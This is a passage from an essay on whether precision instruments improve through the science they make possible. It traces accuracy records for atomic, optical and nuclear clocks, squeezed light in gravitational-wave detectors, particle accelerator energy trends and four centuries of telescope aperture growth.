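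The first fountain to serve as a standard, at the Paris Observatory in 1995, was accurate to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, only about three times better than the best beam clocks of the time. Later fountains reached a few parts in 10¹⁶. *Towards Adoption of an Optical Second* (2018) compares this with Lyons's 1952 prediction that atomic clocks might reach one part in ten billion, which fountains have surpassed by a factor of a million.

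In this case, all three steps are closed links. Physicists used laser-cooled atoms to find a fault in the theory of laser cooling, the corrected theory gave them colder atoms, and the colder atoms gave them a better clock. The same people often worked on several of the steps, and Phillips's employer was responsible for the nation's clocks. They probably could have managed without the corrected theory, since the atoms were already colder than expected before anyone could explain why, and experimenters might have found the best settings by trial and error. But the theory showed which way to change the settings and how cold the atoms could get.

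Experiments with the fountains revealed the next source of error. In 1993 Kurt Gibble and Chu found that very cold caesium atoms shift one another's frequency surprisingly strongly when they collide. Some laboratories responded by building fountains that use rubidium, in which the shift is far smaller.

### From microwaves to light

Strontium has a narrow resonance in red light at 429 trillion Hz, about 47,000 times caesium's frequency. By the formula above, a strontium clock should be far steadier than a caesium clock with the same resonance width. Until the late 1990s, the obstacle was counting the light waves, which oscillate too fast for any electronic circuit to follow. A few laboratories had linked light to microwaves through chains of lasers, but each chain could fill a room and measured only one frequency.

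The *frequency comb* replaced these chains. Hänsch's group near Munich and John Hall's group at JILA, a joint institute of NIST and the University of Colorado, developed it around 1999. A laser that gives off very short, regular pulses produces light at many evenly spaced frequencies:

fₙ = n·f_rep + f₀

Here f_rep is the number of pulses per second, which electronics can count, n is a whole number and f₀ is a small offset common to all the lines. Finding f₀ requires a comb whose highest frequency is at least twice its lowest. Doubling the frequency of line n gives 2n·f_rep + 2f₀, which differs by f₀ from the frequency of line 2n, 2n·f_rep + f₀. With 100 million pulses a second, strontium's frequency lies near line 4,290,000, and it can be found by measuring two radio frequencies, f_rep and f₀.

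Hänsch needed a frequency comb for his laser measurements of hydrogen, so the comb is partly a closed link under the generous definition, but an outside input under a definition that counts only clocks. The glass fibre that gave the comb the width it needed came from Bell Laboratories and was certainly an outside input.

Today's optical clocks hold their atoms still. Ion clocks trap one or a few ions in electric fields, and lattice clocks hold thousands of neutral atoms in the bright or dark spots of crossed laser beams. The laser light shifts the atoms' energy levels, but Hidetoshi Katori in Tokyo proposed using a wavelength that shifts both clock levels equally, so the frequency between them stays the same.

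### Seventy years of accuracy

The table gives the best accuracies that laboratories calculated for their own clocks. Most of the figures since 2016 come from papers cited in *Improved systematic uncertainty evaluation of the 171Yb optical lattice clock NMIJ-Yb1* (2026) and *Inverse identification of thermal-radiative parameters for reduced effective-temperature uncertainty* (2026). The last column follows from general relativity, in which raising a clock by a small height h makes it run faster by a fraction gh/c², where g is the acceleration of gravity and c the speed of light. For one centimetre this fraction is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸.

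| Date | Clock | Uncertainty | Height change with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Caesium beam, NPL | about 10⁻¹⁰ | about 1,000 km |
| 1995 | Caesium fountain, Paris | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 27 m |
| 2010 | Aluminium ion, NIST | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 cm |
| 2016 | Ytterbium ion, Germany | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 3 cm |
| 2019 | Aluminium ion, NIST | below 10⁻¹⁸ | under 1 cm |
| 2024 | Strontium lattice, JILA | 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 7 mm |
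| 2025 | Aluminium ion, NIST | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 5 mm |
| 2025 | Calcium ion in liquid nitrogen, Wuhan | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 4 mm |
| 2025 | Lutetium ion, Singapore | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1 mm |

A tenfold improvement in accuracy took about nine years on average from 1955 to 1995, and about six from 1995 to 2010, with the change to light. Since 2010 it has taken around twelve years judging by the aluminium clocks, or eight if one accepts the lutetium figure. Accuracy has improved roughly exponentially, with a faster period in the middle, but even this well-connected loop has not kept speeding up. More laboratories also joined the work over these decades, so the loop does not fully explain the sustained pace.

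Heat is a good example of how the recent gains came about. Everything at room temperature gives off infrared radiation, which shifts strontium's frequency by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. The shift grows as the fourth power of the temperature, so an error of one degree changes the calculated shift by about 7 × 10⁻¹⁷. To correct for it, physicists need to know the temperature around the atoms and how strongly the atoms respond. Lindvall, Fordell and colleagues (2025), in *88Sr+ optical clock with 7.9×10⁻¹⁹ systematic uncertainty*, credit their result partly to their own earlier measurement of that response, another case of an instrument improving through the science it made possible. The Wuhan group surrounded its ion with liquid nitrogen at 77 K, which cuts the radiation more than 200-fold compared with room temperature. In *Improved systematic evaluation of a strontium optical clock with uncertainty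 below 1×10⁻¹⁸* (2025), a group in Hefei instead modelled the temperature of its vacuum chamber in detail, but heat and the trapping light were still the joint largest sources of error.

A calculated uncertainty can leave out an effect that nobody has thought of, so comparing two clocks is a better test. Arnold, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Lu+ optical frequency references with accuracy verified at the 19th digit*, compared two lutetium clocks for 200 hours and found that they agreed within 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁹. This is strong evidence, but that limit is five times larger than the uncertainty they calculated, and both clocks were in one laboratory. Agreement between laboratories is much harder to show. *International Optical Clock Comparison Using the European Optical Fiber Network* (2026) compared seven clocks at four institutes over two months. The best pair, two ytterbium-ion clocks in Britain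 and Germany, agreed within 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁸. Arnold and colleagues add that comparisons between clocks that use different atoms have shown differences larger than the stated uncertainties allow. Isaac's argument about thermometers applies here, since such clocks are less likely to share a mistake.

Gravity limits these comparisons too. According to Arnold and colleagues, the height difference that matters for gravity is known only to a few centimetres between distant sites, which alone adds an uncertainty of at least 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. Better clocks may reduce this uncertainty, because two good clocks joined by a fibre can be used to measure the height difference between them.

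### Squeezed light in gravitational-wave detectors

The second candidate for a closed link comes from laser interferometers, which use the interference of light to measure tiny changes in length. LIGO, a pair of these instruments in the United States, detects gravitational waves, which are ripples in space-time from events such as colliding black holes. Each splits a laser beam, sends the halves along two arms 4 km long and recombines them. A passing wave changes the arm lengths by a small fraction of a proton's width, which changes the brightness of the recombined light. The brightness also flickers because photons arrive at random. More laser power reduces this flicker relative to the signal but heats and distorts the mirrors.

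In 1981 Carlton Caves at the California Institute of Technology traced the flicker to small random fluctuations of the light field, which quantum theory requires even on the side of the interferometer where no light goes in. He proposed sending *squeezed* light in there, which fluctuates less in the property the detector measures and more in one it doesn't. Richart Slusher's group at Bell Laboratories first produced squeezed light in 1985. GEO600, a detector near Hanover, was using it by 2011, and both LIGO detectors have used it since 2019. In LIGO it roughly halved the power of the flicker at high frequencies, as doubling the laser power would have done, and raised the expected rate of detections by 40 to 50 percent.

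At low frequencies, the larger fluctuations in the other property push the mirrors about. In 2020 the LIGO teams reported measuring this effect on their 40 kg mirrors. Since 2023 they have sent the squeezed light through an extra 300-metre cavity, which adjusts the squeezing to suit each frequency. Theorists had foreseen both the problem and the solution about twenty years earlier.

The use of squeezed light in gravitational-wave detectors is an example of an instrument improving through the science it made possible if the instrument is defined broadly as precision laser optics, because Caves worked from an analysis of the detectors' own noise and laser physicists supplied the technique. It does not qualify if only gravitational-wave detectors count, because what astronomers learned about black holes from the waves played no part in the improvement.

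### A clock in the nucleus

Since 2024 clockmakers have been able to use a new kind of resonance, a transition in an atom's nucleus. The nucleus is far smaller than the cloud of electrons around it and much less sensitive to stray fields, but nuclear transitions almost always need X-rays or gamma rays. The only one known to be within reach of lasers is in thorium-229, at 8.4 electronvolts, or 148 nm in the ultraviolet. Ekkehard Peik and Christian Tamm proposed a clock based on this transition in 2003.

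Toscani De Col, Riebner and colleagues (2026), in *A thorium-229 optical nuclear clock with feedback loop*, describe the long search for the resonance of the thorium-229 nucleus. In 1976 physicists knew only that its energy was below 100 electronvolts. Later estimates were 3.5 and then 7.8 electronvolts, and in 2022 researchers detected the light the nucleus emits and measured 8.338 electronvolts. In 2024 several groups excited the nucleus with lasers. A frequency comb then linked the resonance to an atomic clock, and *Probing the electroweak structure of nuclei with rare atoms and molecules* (2026) reports a million-fold gain in precision.

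In June 2026 Toscani De Col and colleagues in Vienna reported a working clock. Thorium nuclei in a millimetre-sized crystal at room temperature absorb 0.75 percent of the laser light, and a circuit keeps the laser on the resonance. The resonance is at 2 × 10¹⁵ Hz and about 100,000 Hz wide, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 17. By the formula for σ, the clock should wander by about 3 × 10⁻¹² after one second, and it did. But its frequency was reproducible from day to day only to about 5 × 10⁻¹³, roughly a million times worse than the best optical clocks. The group suspects that strain in the crystal is the cause, because different spots gave different frequencies. In Beijing, Huang, Yan and colleagues built a steadier clock, which wandered by 5 × 10⁻¹³ after one second, and found that two separately grown crystals agreed at the 10⁻¹³ level (*A nuclear clock synchronized to 229Th*, 2026).

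Both clocks depend on earlier clock technology. The Beijing laser gets its stability from a frequency comb and a cold silicon cavity, and the Vienna group checked its clock against an ytterbium-ion clock. The thorium and the gamma-ray measurements from nuclear physics came from outside clock technology. Huang and colleagues grew their better crystal from a solution containing 1.4 micrograms of thorium-229, which is so scarce that they had almost no chance to improve the recipe by repeating it.

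The nuclear clock is already useful for physics. The energy of its resonance is low because two much larger energies almost cancel, so a slight change in the forces inside the nucleus would shift it a great deal. Some theories of dark matter predict that these forces oscillate regularly. The Vienna group saw no such oscillation over 23 hours, which sets a stricter limit on some kinds of dark matter than atomic clocks have.

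### Why the second has not changed

Optical clocks have been better than caesium clocks for well over a decade, but caesium still defines the second. The international plan for replacing it requires optical clocks with uncertainties of 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ or less, and agreement between institutes to within 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. Several clocks meet the first condition, but the European comparison fell just short of the second.

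The General Conference on Weights and Measures, meeting in Versailles from 13 to 15 October 2026, left the definition of the second unchanged because members could not agree on a replacement, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Die Sekunde bleibt*. The Conference asked for a proposal and a date by its next meeting in 2030. Some physicists want to base the new definition on one atom, while others prefer an average over several. In January, BIPM's *Draft Resolutions of the General Conference on Weights and Measures* (2026) had also pointed to inconsistencies between clocks and to unmet conditions, such as regular use of optical clocks to calibrate international atomic time. By April, a strontium clock in Paris had completed a year of such calibrations, according to LNE-OP's *Optical clocks steering TAI* (2026). The Conference also voted to end leap seconds from May 2027, as Geo News' *World timekeepers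 vote to abolish leap second by 2027* (2026) reports.

The limiting step in timekeeping is therefore now comparing clocks across borders and agreeing on which atom to use, rather than building better clocks. Physicists can compare two optical clocks directly to 18 digits, but they can't state either frequency in hertz more precisely than caesium allows. Lindvall and colleagues averaged over ten months to measure their clock's frequency with a fractional uncertainty of 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁷. They believe this is the most accurate value for any optical frequency, although they put the clock's own uncertainty more than a hundred times lower.

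## Performance records of telescopes and particle accelerators

Atomic clocks improved at a roughly exponential pace for seventy years. The record for particle accelerators is longer and much steeper, and the record for telescopes covers four centuries. An accelerator uses electric fields to give charged particles energy, and physicists study what comes out when the particles hit something. They measure the energy in *electronvolts* (eV), where one electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it moves through a potential difference of one volt. Common multiples are the keV (a thousand), the MeV (a million), the GeV (a billion) and the TeV (a trillion). For the closed-link test, all particle accelerators count as one kind of instrument, and all visible-light telescopes as another.

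### The Livingston chart

Stanley Livingston built the first cyclotron, an early circular accelerator, as Ernest Lawrence's student at Berkeley. He later plotted the energy of new accelerators on a logarithmic scale against the year they started, and the best machines fell close to a straight line. Symmetry's *Livingston plot* dates the chart to a 1954 book and gives the rise as tenfold every six years. In 1980 Wolfgang Panofsky, director of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, updated the chart in *Needs versus means in high-energy physics* and put the rise at tenfold every seven years.

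The rate of improvement in particle accelerators depends on how energy is measured. A collision can only make new particles out of its usable energy, which physicists call centre-of-mass energy. When a beam hits a target at rest, usable energy grows as the square root of the beam energy. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance*, a Livingston chart normally shows the energy a beam would need to reach the same usable energy by hitting a stationary proton. On that measure, Palmer found in *High Energy Colliders* that energy rose 33-fold per decade over six decades, which is a bit less than sixfold per decade in usable energy. In *Modern and Future Colliders*, Shiltsev and Zimmermann (2020) looked only at colliders, which smash two beams into each other, and found that usable energy rose tenfold per decade until the early 1990s.

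This growth came from a succession of methods. Panofsky observed that every accelerator technology eventually saturated and that a new idea then took over. If each method raises the record tenfold before it stalls, and a new one arrives every seven years, the chart shows a straight line even though no single method improved at a steady rate.

The line doesn't show why the ideas kept arriving. Suppose the performance level reached, A, improves at a rate proportional to I × A^φ, where I is outside inputs such as money and staff, and φ is the loop strength. If φ is one and I is constant, A grows exponentially. If φ is zero, so that earlier machines contribute nothing to later ones, but I grows exponentially, A soon grows exponentially too. Both cases look the same on a chart. The second is plausible for accelerators, because Livingston's first cyclotron used a 4-inch magnet and its modern successors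 cost billions.

*Prospects for Colliders and Collider Physics to the 1 PeV Energy Scale* points out that physicists probably care about the ratios between particle masses. If so, the right measure of progress is the logarithm of the energy, and exponential growth in accelerator energy amounts to a steady advance in physics.

### How each method ran out

A cyclotron keeps ions circling between the poles of a magnet, and an alternating voltage pushes them each time they cross a gap. The machine therefore doesn't need a high voltage. An account from the National Academies Press reports that Livingston's reached 80 keV in January 1931 with only a thousand volts. This works because a faster ion travels round a proportionally larger circle, so the time per turn is

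T = 2πm / qB

where m is the ion's mass, q its charge and B the magnetic field. Speed doesn't appear in the formula, so one fixed frequency suits every ion.

A proton's mass increases with its energy, as relativity requires. At 100 MeV it is about 11 percent heavier than at rest, so it takes longer to complete each turn in a cyclotron and falls behind the accelerating voltage. According to *LRL Accelerators, The 184-Inch Synchrocyclotron*, a booklet from Lawrence's laboratory, ions fell hopelessly out of step after 70 to 100 turns. Reaching 10 MeV therefore took about 100,000 volts. Lawrence wanted 100 MeV from his new 184-inch cyclotron, which would have required a million volts and caused serious sparking.

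Vladimir Veksler in the Soviet Union in 1944 and Edwin McMillan in the United States in 1945 independently discovered *phase stability*, which made it possible to keep accelerating ions as they get heavier. Lowering the frequency of the accelerating voltage compensates for the added mass, but the ions in a bunch have slightly different energies, so no single frequency fits them all. Veksler and McMillan realised that these differences correct themselves if the ions cross the gap while the voltage is falling. An ion with too much energy is heavier, so it arrives late and gets a weaker push, while one with too little arrives early and gets a stronger push. Both drift back towards the right energy, so the operator can lower the frequency gradually and accelerate the whole bunch.

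In *A history of the synchrotron*, McMillan (1984) recalls that he thought of phase stability at Los Alamos while planning his return to Berkeley, having spent much of his time before the war designing and running cyclotrons. The idea passes the closed-link test because he was solving a problem he knew from the cyclotron, although relativity came from elsewhere. The money also came from elsewhere, as the US Army's Manhattan Project paid to convert the 184-inch cyclotron, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). In *The Principle of Phase Stability and the Accelerator Program at Berkeley, 1945-1954*, Lofgren (1994) counts six accelerators at Berkeley that used the principle within nine years, and credits the surge to both the discovery and the end of the war.

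Even with phase stability, a cyclotron needs iron across its whole circle, and the weight of the iron grows roughly as the cube of the radius. The *synchrotron* avoids this by raising the magnetic field in step with the particles' energy, so the particles stay on one circle and a ring of magnets is enough. Mark Oliphant proposed this design in 1943. Wilson's *Fifty Years of Synchrotrons* dates the first demonstration to August 1946, at 8 MeV in a converted machine in Britain, and the second to two months later, at 70 MeV in a General Electric laboratory.

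The early synchrotrons held their beams loosely. Particles wandered so far from the ideal path that the vacuum chamber had to be wide, and the magnets around it enormous. In 1952 Livingston, Ernest Courant and Hartland Snyder at Brookhaven, near New York, proposed *strong focusing*. A magnet that squeezes a beam horizontally spreads it vertically, so it seems that nothing can be gained. But take two lenses of focal lengths f and −f, a distance d apart. Together they behave like one lens of focal length F, where

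1/F = d / f²

The combined focal length is positive, so the pair focuses whichever lens comes first. Lenses with focal lengths of 10 m and −10 m, placed 5 m apart, have a combined focal length of 20 m. This happens because the beam is always wider at the converging lens than at the diverging one, and a lens bends particles more the farther they are from its axis. Magnets that alternate around the ring can therefore hold the beam tightly both horizontally and vertically. The Brookhaven group had its own new synchrotron in mind, but Nicholas Christofilos, an engineer in Athens who had no accelerator, had already applied for a patent on the same idea, so this is not a clear case of an accelerator leading to its own improvement.

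Fixed targets became the main obstacle to higher collision energies. When a beam hits a proton at rest, most of its energy goes into moving the debris forward. For a beam proton of energy E, the usable energy is about √(2E·mc²), where mc² is the proton's rest energy of 0.938 GeV. A 6,500 GeV proton hitting a fixed target provides about 110 GeV, but if two such protons collide head-on, all 13,000 GeV is usable. Matching that with a fixed target would take a beam of about 90 million GeV. With the magnets of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), this would require a ring about 370,000 km around, nearly the distance to the Moon.

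Rolf Widerøe, a Norwegian engineer, had filed a patent on head-on collisions in 1943. It took almost two decades for anyone to make them work, because a beam is extremely thin compared with a block of matter and most particles pass through the other beam without hitting anything. The measure of how often they hit is *luminosity*,

L = f N₁N₂ / (4πσ₁σ₂)

where f is how often two bunches meet, N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of particles in them, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the beam's width and height. Groups in Italy, the Soviet Union and the United States got the first colliders going in the early 1960s. The luminosity of the Italian one was about two billion times lower than the LHC's.

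| Collider | Years running | Highest energy per beam (GeV) | Usable energy (GeV) | Beam energy for the same result on a fixed target (TeV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR, CERN | 1971–80 | 31.4 | 63 | 2.1 |
| Proton–antiproton collider, CERN | 1981–90 | 455 | 910 | 440 |
| Tevatron, Fermilab | 1987–2011 | 980 | 1,960 | 2,050 |
| LHC, CERN | since 2009 | 6,500 | 13,000 | 90,000 |

The first three columns follow Shiltsev and Zimmermann, and the last is calculated. The LHC has since reached 13,600 GeV. Much of the height of the modern Livingston chart comes from the last column, which reflects the gain from aiming beams at each other instead of at a fixed target.

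### The antiproton, from discovery to beam

A proton can produce an antiproton, its antimatter counterpart, by hitting another proton at rest only if it has a kinetic energy of at least 5.6 GeV, six times its rest energy. Berkeley's designers built the Bevatron synchrotron to reach 6.2 GeV with this in mind, and Emilio Segrè, Owen Chamberlain and their colleagues found the antiproton there in 1955.

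Twenty years later, physicists wanted to find the W and Z, the particles that carry the weak nuclear force. Theory predicted masses of roughly 80 to 90 GeV. CERN had a proton synchrotron nearly seven kilometres round, but its 400 GeV beam provided only 27 GeV of usable energy when it hit a fixed target. An antiproton has the same mass as a proton and the opposite charge, so the same magnets can steer it round the ring in the other direction. By colliding protons with antiprotons, CERN could get more than 500 GeV of usable energy without building a second ring.

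The difficulty was getting enough antiprotons. *Stochastic Cooling and the Accumulation of Antiprotons* (van der Meer, 1984) describes how CERN made them by firing protons at a copper target, which produced one batch every 2.4 seconds. A special ring collected them for about a day, until it held around 10¹¹, which works out at some three million per batch. The antiprotons left the target with such a spread of speeds and directions that a ring could not have stacked thousands of batches, or passed them on to the synchrotron, without first narrowing the spread (Europhysics News, 1979).

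Simon van der Meer's solution was *stochastic cooling*. A sensor on the ring measures how far, on average, a small sample of passing particles is from the ideal path. A cable takes the signal across the ring by a shorter route, so it reaches an electrode before the particles do, and the electrode pushes them back toward that path. Each push is very inefficient because the correction for one particle also reflects the random positions of its neighbours, but the ring repeats it on every turn. Van der Meer wrote his first note on the method in 1972. According to CERN Courier, the laboratory's magazine, colleagues then tested it in CERN's earlier proton collider, the ISR, and built a trial ring from the parts of an old experiment. CERN found the W and Z in 1983. Caspers and Mohl (2012), in *Simon van der Meer*, write that without cooling the antiprotons would never have reached the required density.

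This case easily satisfies the test, because an accelerator revealed a particle, the particle suggested a new kind of beam, and the beam made a more powerful accelerator. Its importance is easy to overstate, though. Physicists expected the antiproton on theoretical grounds long before 1955, and electron–positron colliders sent matter and antimatter round one ring before proton–antiproton colliders did, using a particle that Carl Anderson had discovered in cosmic rays. The Tevatron collided antiprotons until 2011, but the LHC replaced them with a second beam of protons, which travels in its own bore of the same magnets. Protons are so much easier to make in quantity that the LHC's luminosity is about fifty times the Tevatron's.

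Apart from the antiproton, it is hard to find a discovery about matter that accelerator builders used to reach higher energies. They mostly learned how beams behave. According to Panofsky, Lawrence built the first cyclotron without any real analysis of what kept its beam together, and others built storage rings, in which beams circulate for hours, before they fully understood what made them stable. *High energy particle colliders* (Shiltsev, 2012) describes how the electric and magnetic forces of two crossing bunches disturb each other, and how the beams widen above a certain density. Builders have worked around this with very flat bunches and careful tuning, but it still limits most colliders.

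If knowledge of beams counts as the instrument's own science, accelerators have a strong feedback loop, with many cases in which that knowledge improved the machines. If only particle physics counts, the antiproton is almost the only case. The first reading fits the definition better, since researchers did gain knowledge of beams by using accelerators. But the improvement then comes from engineering experience, and would probably have been nearly as great if the machines had made no discoveries in particle physics.

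### Where the chart bends

The maximum energy of a proton ring is E = 0.3·B·R, where E is in GeV, the magnetic field B is in tesla and the bending radius R is in metres. The LHC's superconducting magnets are about four times as strong as iron ones, and going beyond the energy they allow requires a bigger ring.

Electrons in a ring lose energy as radiation on every turn, in proportion to E⁴/R, so doubling their energy in the same ring makes them lose sixteen times as much per turn. Protons, which are 1,836 times heavier, lose about ten trillion times less at the same energy. A straight accelerator avoids this loss, but electrons pass through each section only once, and Stanford's three-kilometre one reached at most 21 million volts per metre.

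Panofsky recounts that Enrico Fermi half-jokingly proposed in the late 1940s that the ultimate accelerator would be a ring of magnets around the Earth. A Soviet colleague later asked Panofsky what it would cost, and he answered that the American and Soviet defence budgets together would cover it in two years. With iron magnets and a fixed target, Fermi's ring would have had a usable energy of about 2,700 GeV, a fifth of what the LHC reaches in 27 km. Extrapolating one method led to an absurd design, while new methods reached higher energies for far less money. However, no method since colliding beams has done as much to reduce the size and cost of reaching a given energy.

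Shiltsev wrote in 2012 that progress in energy had drastically slowed since the early 1990s. If energy had kept growing at its earlier rate, it would have reached about 200 TeV twenty years after the Tevatron and would now be about 15,000 TeV, over a thousand times the LHC's energy. One cause of the slowdown was clearly money. The Soviet Union's 6 TeV collider project ended in 1991, and the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas in 1993, after construction had started. The Texas machine would have reached 40 TeV, which would have kept the record almost exactly on the earlier trend if it had opened around 2000. The technology existed, but governments would have had to keep paying for larger and larger machines. Energy per dollar had improved enormously since the 1930s, but not as fast as energy itself, so each record cost more than the one before. Shiltsev and Zimmermann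 add that the magnets developed for the cancelled machines helped make later colliders cheaper.

Luminosity kept rising, but it is a poor substitute for energy in a proton collider. By a rough rule in Shiltsev and Zimmermann, the mass of the heaviest particle such a collider can find grows as the energy to the power 2/3 times the total number of collisions to the power 1/6. Matching the effect of a tenfold rise in energy would take ten thousand times as many collisions.

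On 22 May 2026 the CERN Council named the Future Circular Collider as its preferred successor to the LHC (CERN, 2026). The collider would collide electrons with positrons in a new ring 90.7 km in circumference (CERN Courier, *CERN Council updates the European Strategy*, 2026). The Council has not approved construction, but it asked CERN's management for a funding plan so that it can decide by 2028. The LHC will run until 2041.

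The new machine would reach 0.365 TeV, far below the LHC, because it is meant for precision. Electrons are elementary particles, unlike protons, so their collisions are cleaner. The 15-year programme would produce 2.7 million Higgs bosons, according to CERN Courier. The machine's usable energy would be only about 1.7 times that of CERN's last electron collider, which closed in 2000. A 100 TeV proton collider could follow in the same tunnel after about 2070, according to Superinteressante's *Comitê oficializa planos de construir o maior acelerador de partículas do mundo* (2026). Even on that schedule, energy would double about every 17 years, compared with every three years before 1990.

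The first stage would cost about 15 billion Swiss francs, roughly thirteen times CERN's entire 2020 budget. In October, Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *CERN* (2026) quoted a Financial Times interview in which CERN's director-general, Mark Thomson, urged Europe to pay for it. Germany, the largest contributor, has expressed doubts about the cost in the past. *Πράσινο φως του CERN για τον αντικαταστάτη του Μεγάλου Επιταχυντή Αδρονίων (LHC)* (Pratikakis, 2026) reports that some physicists also object, arguing that the project would use up the field's money for decades and that the technology for the 100 TeV stage doesn't exist yet. France's public debate on the project ended on 1 October, and its organisers will publish their conclusions on 3 December, according to Lyon Capitale's *Fin du débat public sur le futur collisionneur du CERN*.

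### Four centuries of larger telescopes

The usual measure of a telescope is its *aperture*, the diameter of its main lens or mirror. A telescope with twice the aperture collects four times the light. Racine (2003), in *The Historical Growth of Telescope Aperture*, compiled the apertures and dates of 177 telescopes from Galileo's day onwards and found that the largest useful aperture doubled about every 50 years.

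The smooth curve for telescopes also combines several methods. A simple lens focuses each colour at a different distance, which leaves coloured fringes around a star. Seventeenth-century astronomers reduced the effect by making telescopes typically 150 times as long as they were wide, and some reached 150 feet. Their apertures doubled every 25 years until the tubes became unmanageable. Racine calculates that this trend, had it continued, would have led to a 100-metre telescope by 1900.

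Isaac Newton avoided the colour problem in 1668 by using a mirror, which reflects all colours alike. In 1758 John Dollond described the *achromatic* lens, which joins a converging lens of one glass to a diverging lens of another so that their colour errors cancel. The first achromats had only about a quarter of the aperture of the old long telescopes, yet they gave better images and were easier to use. Their apertures then doubled every 45 years. In 1897 the Yerkes Observatory near Chicago completed a 1.02-metre achromat. A 1.2-metre lens made for the Paris exhibition of 1900 contributed little to astronomy. Beyond that size, glassmakers could not make good enough glass, and the long tubes were hard to support.

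Builders can support a telescope mirror from behind because light doesn't pass through its glass. But the mirror still sags under its own weight, by an amount that grows as D⁴/t², where D is the diameter and t the thickness. Doubling the diameter therefore requires a mirror four times thicker, and so sixteen times heavier, to keep the sag the same. The Keck telescopes in Hawaii avoided this problem in the 1990s by each using 36 separate hexagonal segments, which act as a single mirror ten metres wide. Sensors measure how the segments have shifted, and computers, which were developed outside astronomy, move them back into line.

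Racine notes that telescopes' light-collecting area grew a millionfold in 400 years, while accelerators' energy grew by a similar factor in 60. (He also gives seven years as the doubling time for accelerators, but a millionfold rise in 60 years means three.) He thinks people and money explain much of the difference, since particle physics papers have ten to twenty times as many authors as astronomy papers. Second-rank telescopes also began to grow faster after the 1950s, when countries pooled their resources. But he also credits a colleague with observing that telescope making had always depended on a large and very accurate surface. Accelerator builders could change their approach, as they did when they pointed two beams at each other.

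Aperture is also an incomplete measure of a telescope's performance. Electronic cameras and *adaptive optics*, which corrects for blurring by the atmosphere, have made existing telescopes far more powerful without changing their size. Important discoveries also sometimes come from small telescopes. The astronomer Virginia Trimble points out that Cecilia Payne used routine spectra taken at Harvard to find that stars consist mostly of hydrogen.

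### Fraunhofer's dark lines

Dollond's recipe depends on knowing exactly how strongly each glass bends each colour. Joseph Fraunhofer, who ran an optical workshop in Bavaria, wanted to measure this. He could measure the angle at which a prism bent red or blue sunlight, but the colours shade into each other, so nobody can say exactly where a particular red is. In 1814 he looked at the solar spectrum through the telescope of a surveying instrument and saw hundreds of dark lines crossing it. They always fell at the same colours, whatever glass the prism was made of. He labelled the strongest lines with letters and used them as marks to measure every sample of glass at the same colours.

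The modern version of the calculation shows how much precision mattered. Each glass has a number V, which Ernst Abbe, the microscope theorist, later defined as

V = (n_D − 1) / (n_F − n_C)

where n is the refractive index at Fraunhofer's lines C (red), D (yellow) and F (blue). A high V means little spreading of colours. Let P be the power of the finished lens, meaning one divided by its focal length. The two parts must have powers that add up to P, and their colour errors cancel only if

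P₁/V₁ + P₂/V₂ = 0

The Abbe number V is about 64 for typical crown glass and about 36 for flint glass. An achromatic lens combines a crown lens 2.3 times as strong as the finished lens with a diverging flint lens 1.3 times as strong. If the measured V of the flint is wrong by one percent, about two percent of the colour error of a simple lens remains. In a telescope with a focal length of 4.3 metres, this spreads red and blue about 1.5 mm apart along the axis, roughly twice the depth over which a star looks sharp.

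Fraunhofer built a telescope of about that length, with an aperture of 24 cm, for the observatory at Dorpat, now Tartu in Estonia. It arrived in 1824 in 22 boxes and was the largest achromatic telescope in the world. This is a very clear closed link, because within about ten years Fraunhofer himself used a small telescope to find dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight, used the lines to measure glass, and made better telescopes with the results. He did this without knowing what caused the lines, which nobody could explain until 1859. The work of Pierre-Louis Guinand, a Swiss craftsman, also mattered, since he had worked out how to make large pieces of even flint glass by stirring the melt.

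There is no sign in the performance record that Fraunhofer's dark lines sped up the growth of telescopes. Racine's curve for lens telescopes predicts an aperture of 28 cm for 1824, slightly more than Fraunhofer achieved, and its slope is the same before and after. The record can't show whether the curve would have flattened without the dark lines or whether opticians would have kept up the pace by trial and error.

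### The largest telescopes now

Racine's formula for the largest mirrors is a diameter of 2.3 metres in 1900, doubling every 48 years.

| Year | Telescope | Aperture (m) | The formula's value (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1785 | Herschel, "large 20-foot" | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 1917 | Mount Wilson | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 1948 | Palomar | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| 1990s | Keck | 10 | about 9 |
| 2009 | Gran Telescopio Canarias | 10.4 | 11.1 |

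The Gran Telescopio Canarias on La Palma is still the largest single optical telescope, according to the forum post *Largest Telescopes through Time*, although the Large Binocular Telescope in Arizona collects more light with two mirrors on one mount. Extrapolations of telescope growth have been too optimistic. ING (2002), from an observatory on the same island as the Gran Telescopio Canarias, fitted an exponential curve to the world's total mirror area and included a 30-metre telescope for 2010 and a 100-metre one for 2020, neither of which has been built. It also calculated, as a joke, that mirrors would cover the whole Earth by about 2405.

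The European Southern Observatory is building the Extremely Large Telescope in Chile, with a segmented mirror 39.3 metres across, a much larger increase in size than the trend would imply. The forum post gives 2027 as the date of its first light, but by 2025 the observatory had moved the date to 2029. Two American-led projects, with mirrors 25 and 30 metres across, are further behind, and in 2025 the US National Science Foundation moved only the smaller one into its final design stage.

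Racine's formula for the growth of telescopes predicts a diameter of 39 metres only in the 2090s. The European Extremely Large Telescope, due in 2029, will have about 2.7 times the diameter the formula gives for that year. William Herschel's most ambitious telescope, finished in 1789, had 2.6 times the diameter given for its year, but it produced poorer images than his 0.45-metre telescope and he hardly used it. Racine excludes such failures from his fit, which is partly why the curve looks so regular. The European telescope has a better chance of success because its mirror is made of segments, which already work in the Keck telescopes, so engineers don't need to make one perfect surface 39 metres wide.

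## Where the parts came from: contributions of outside industries

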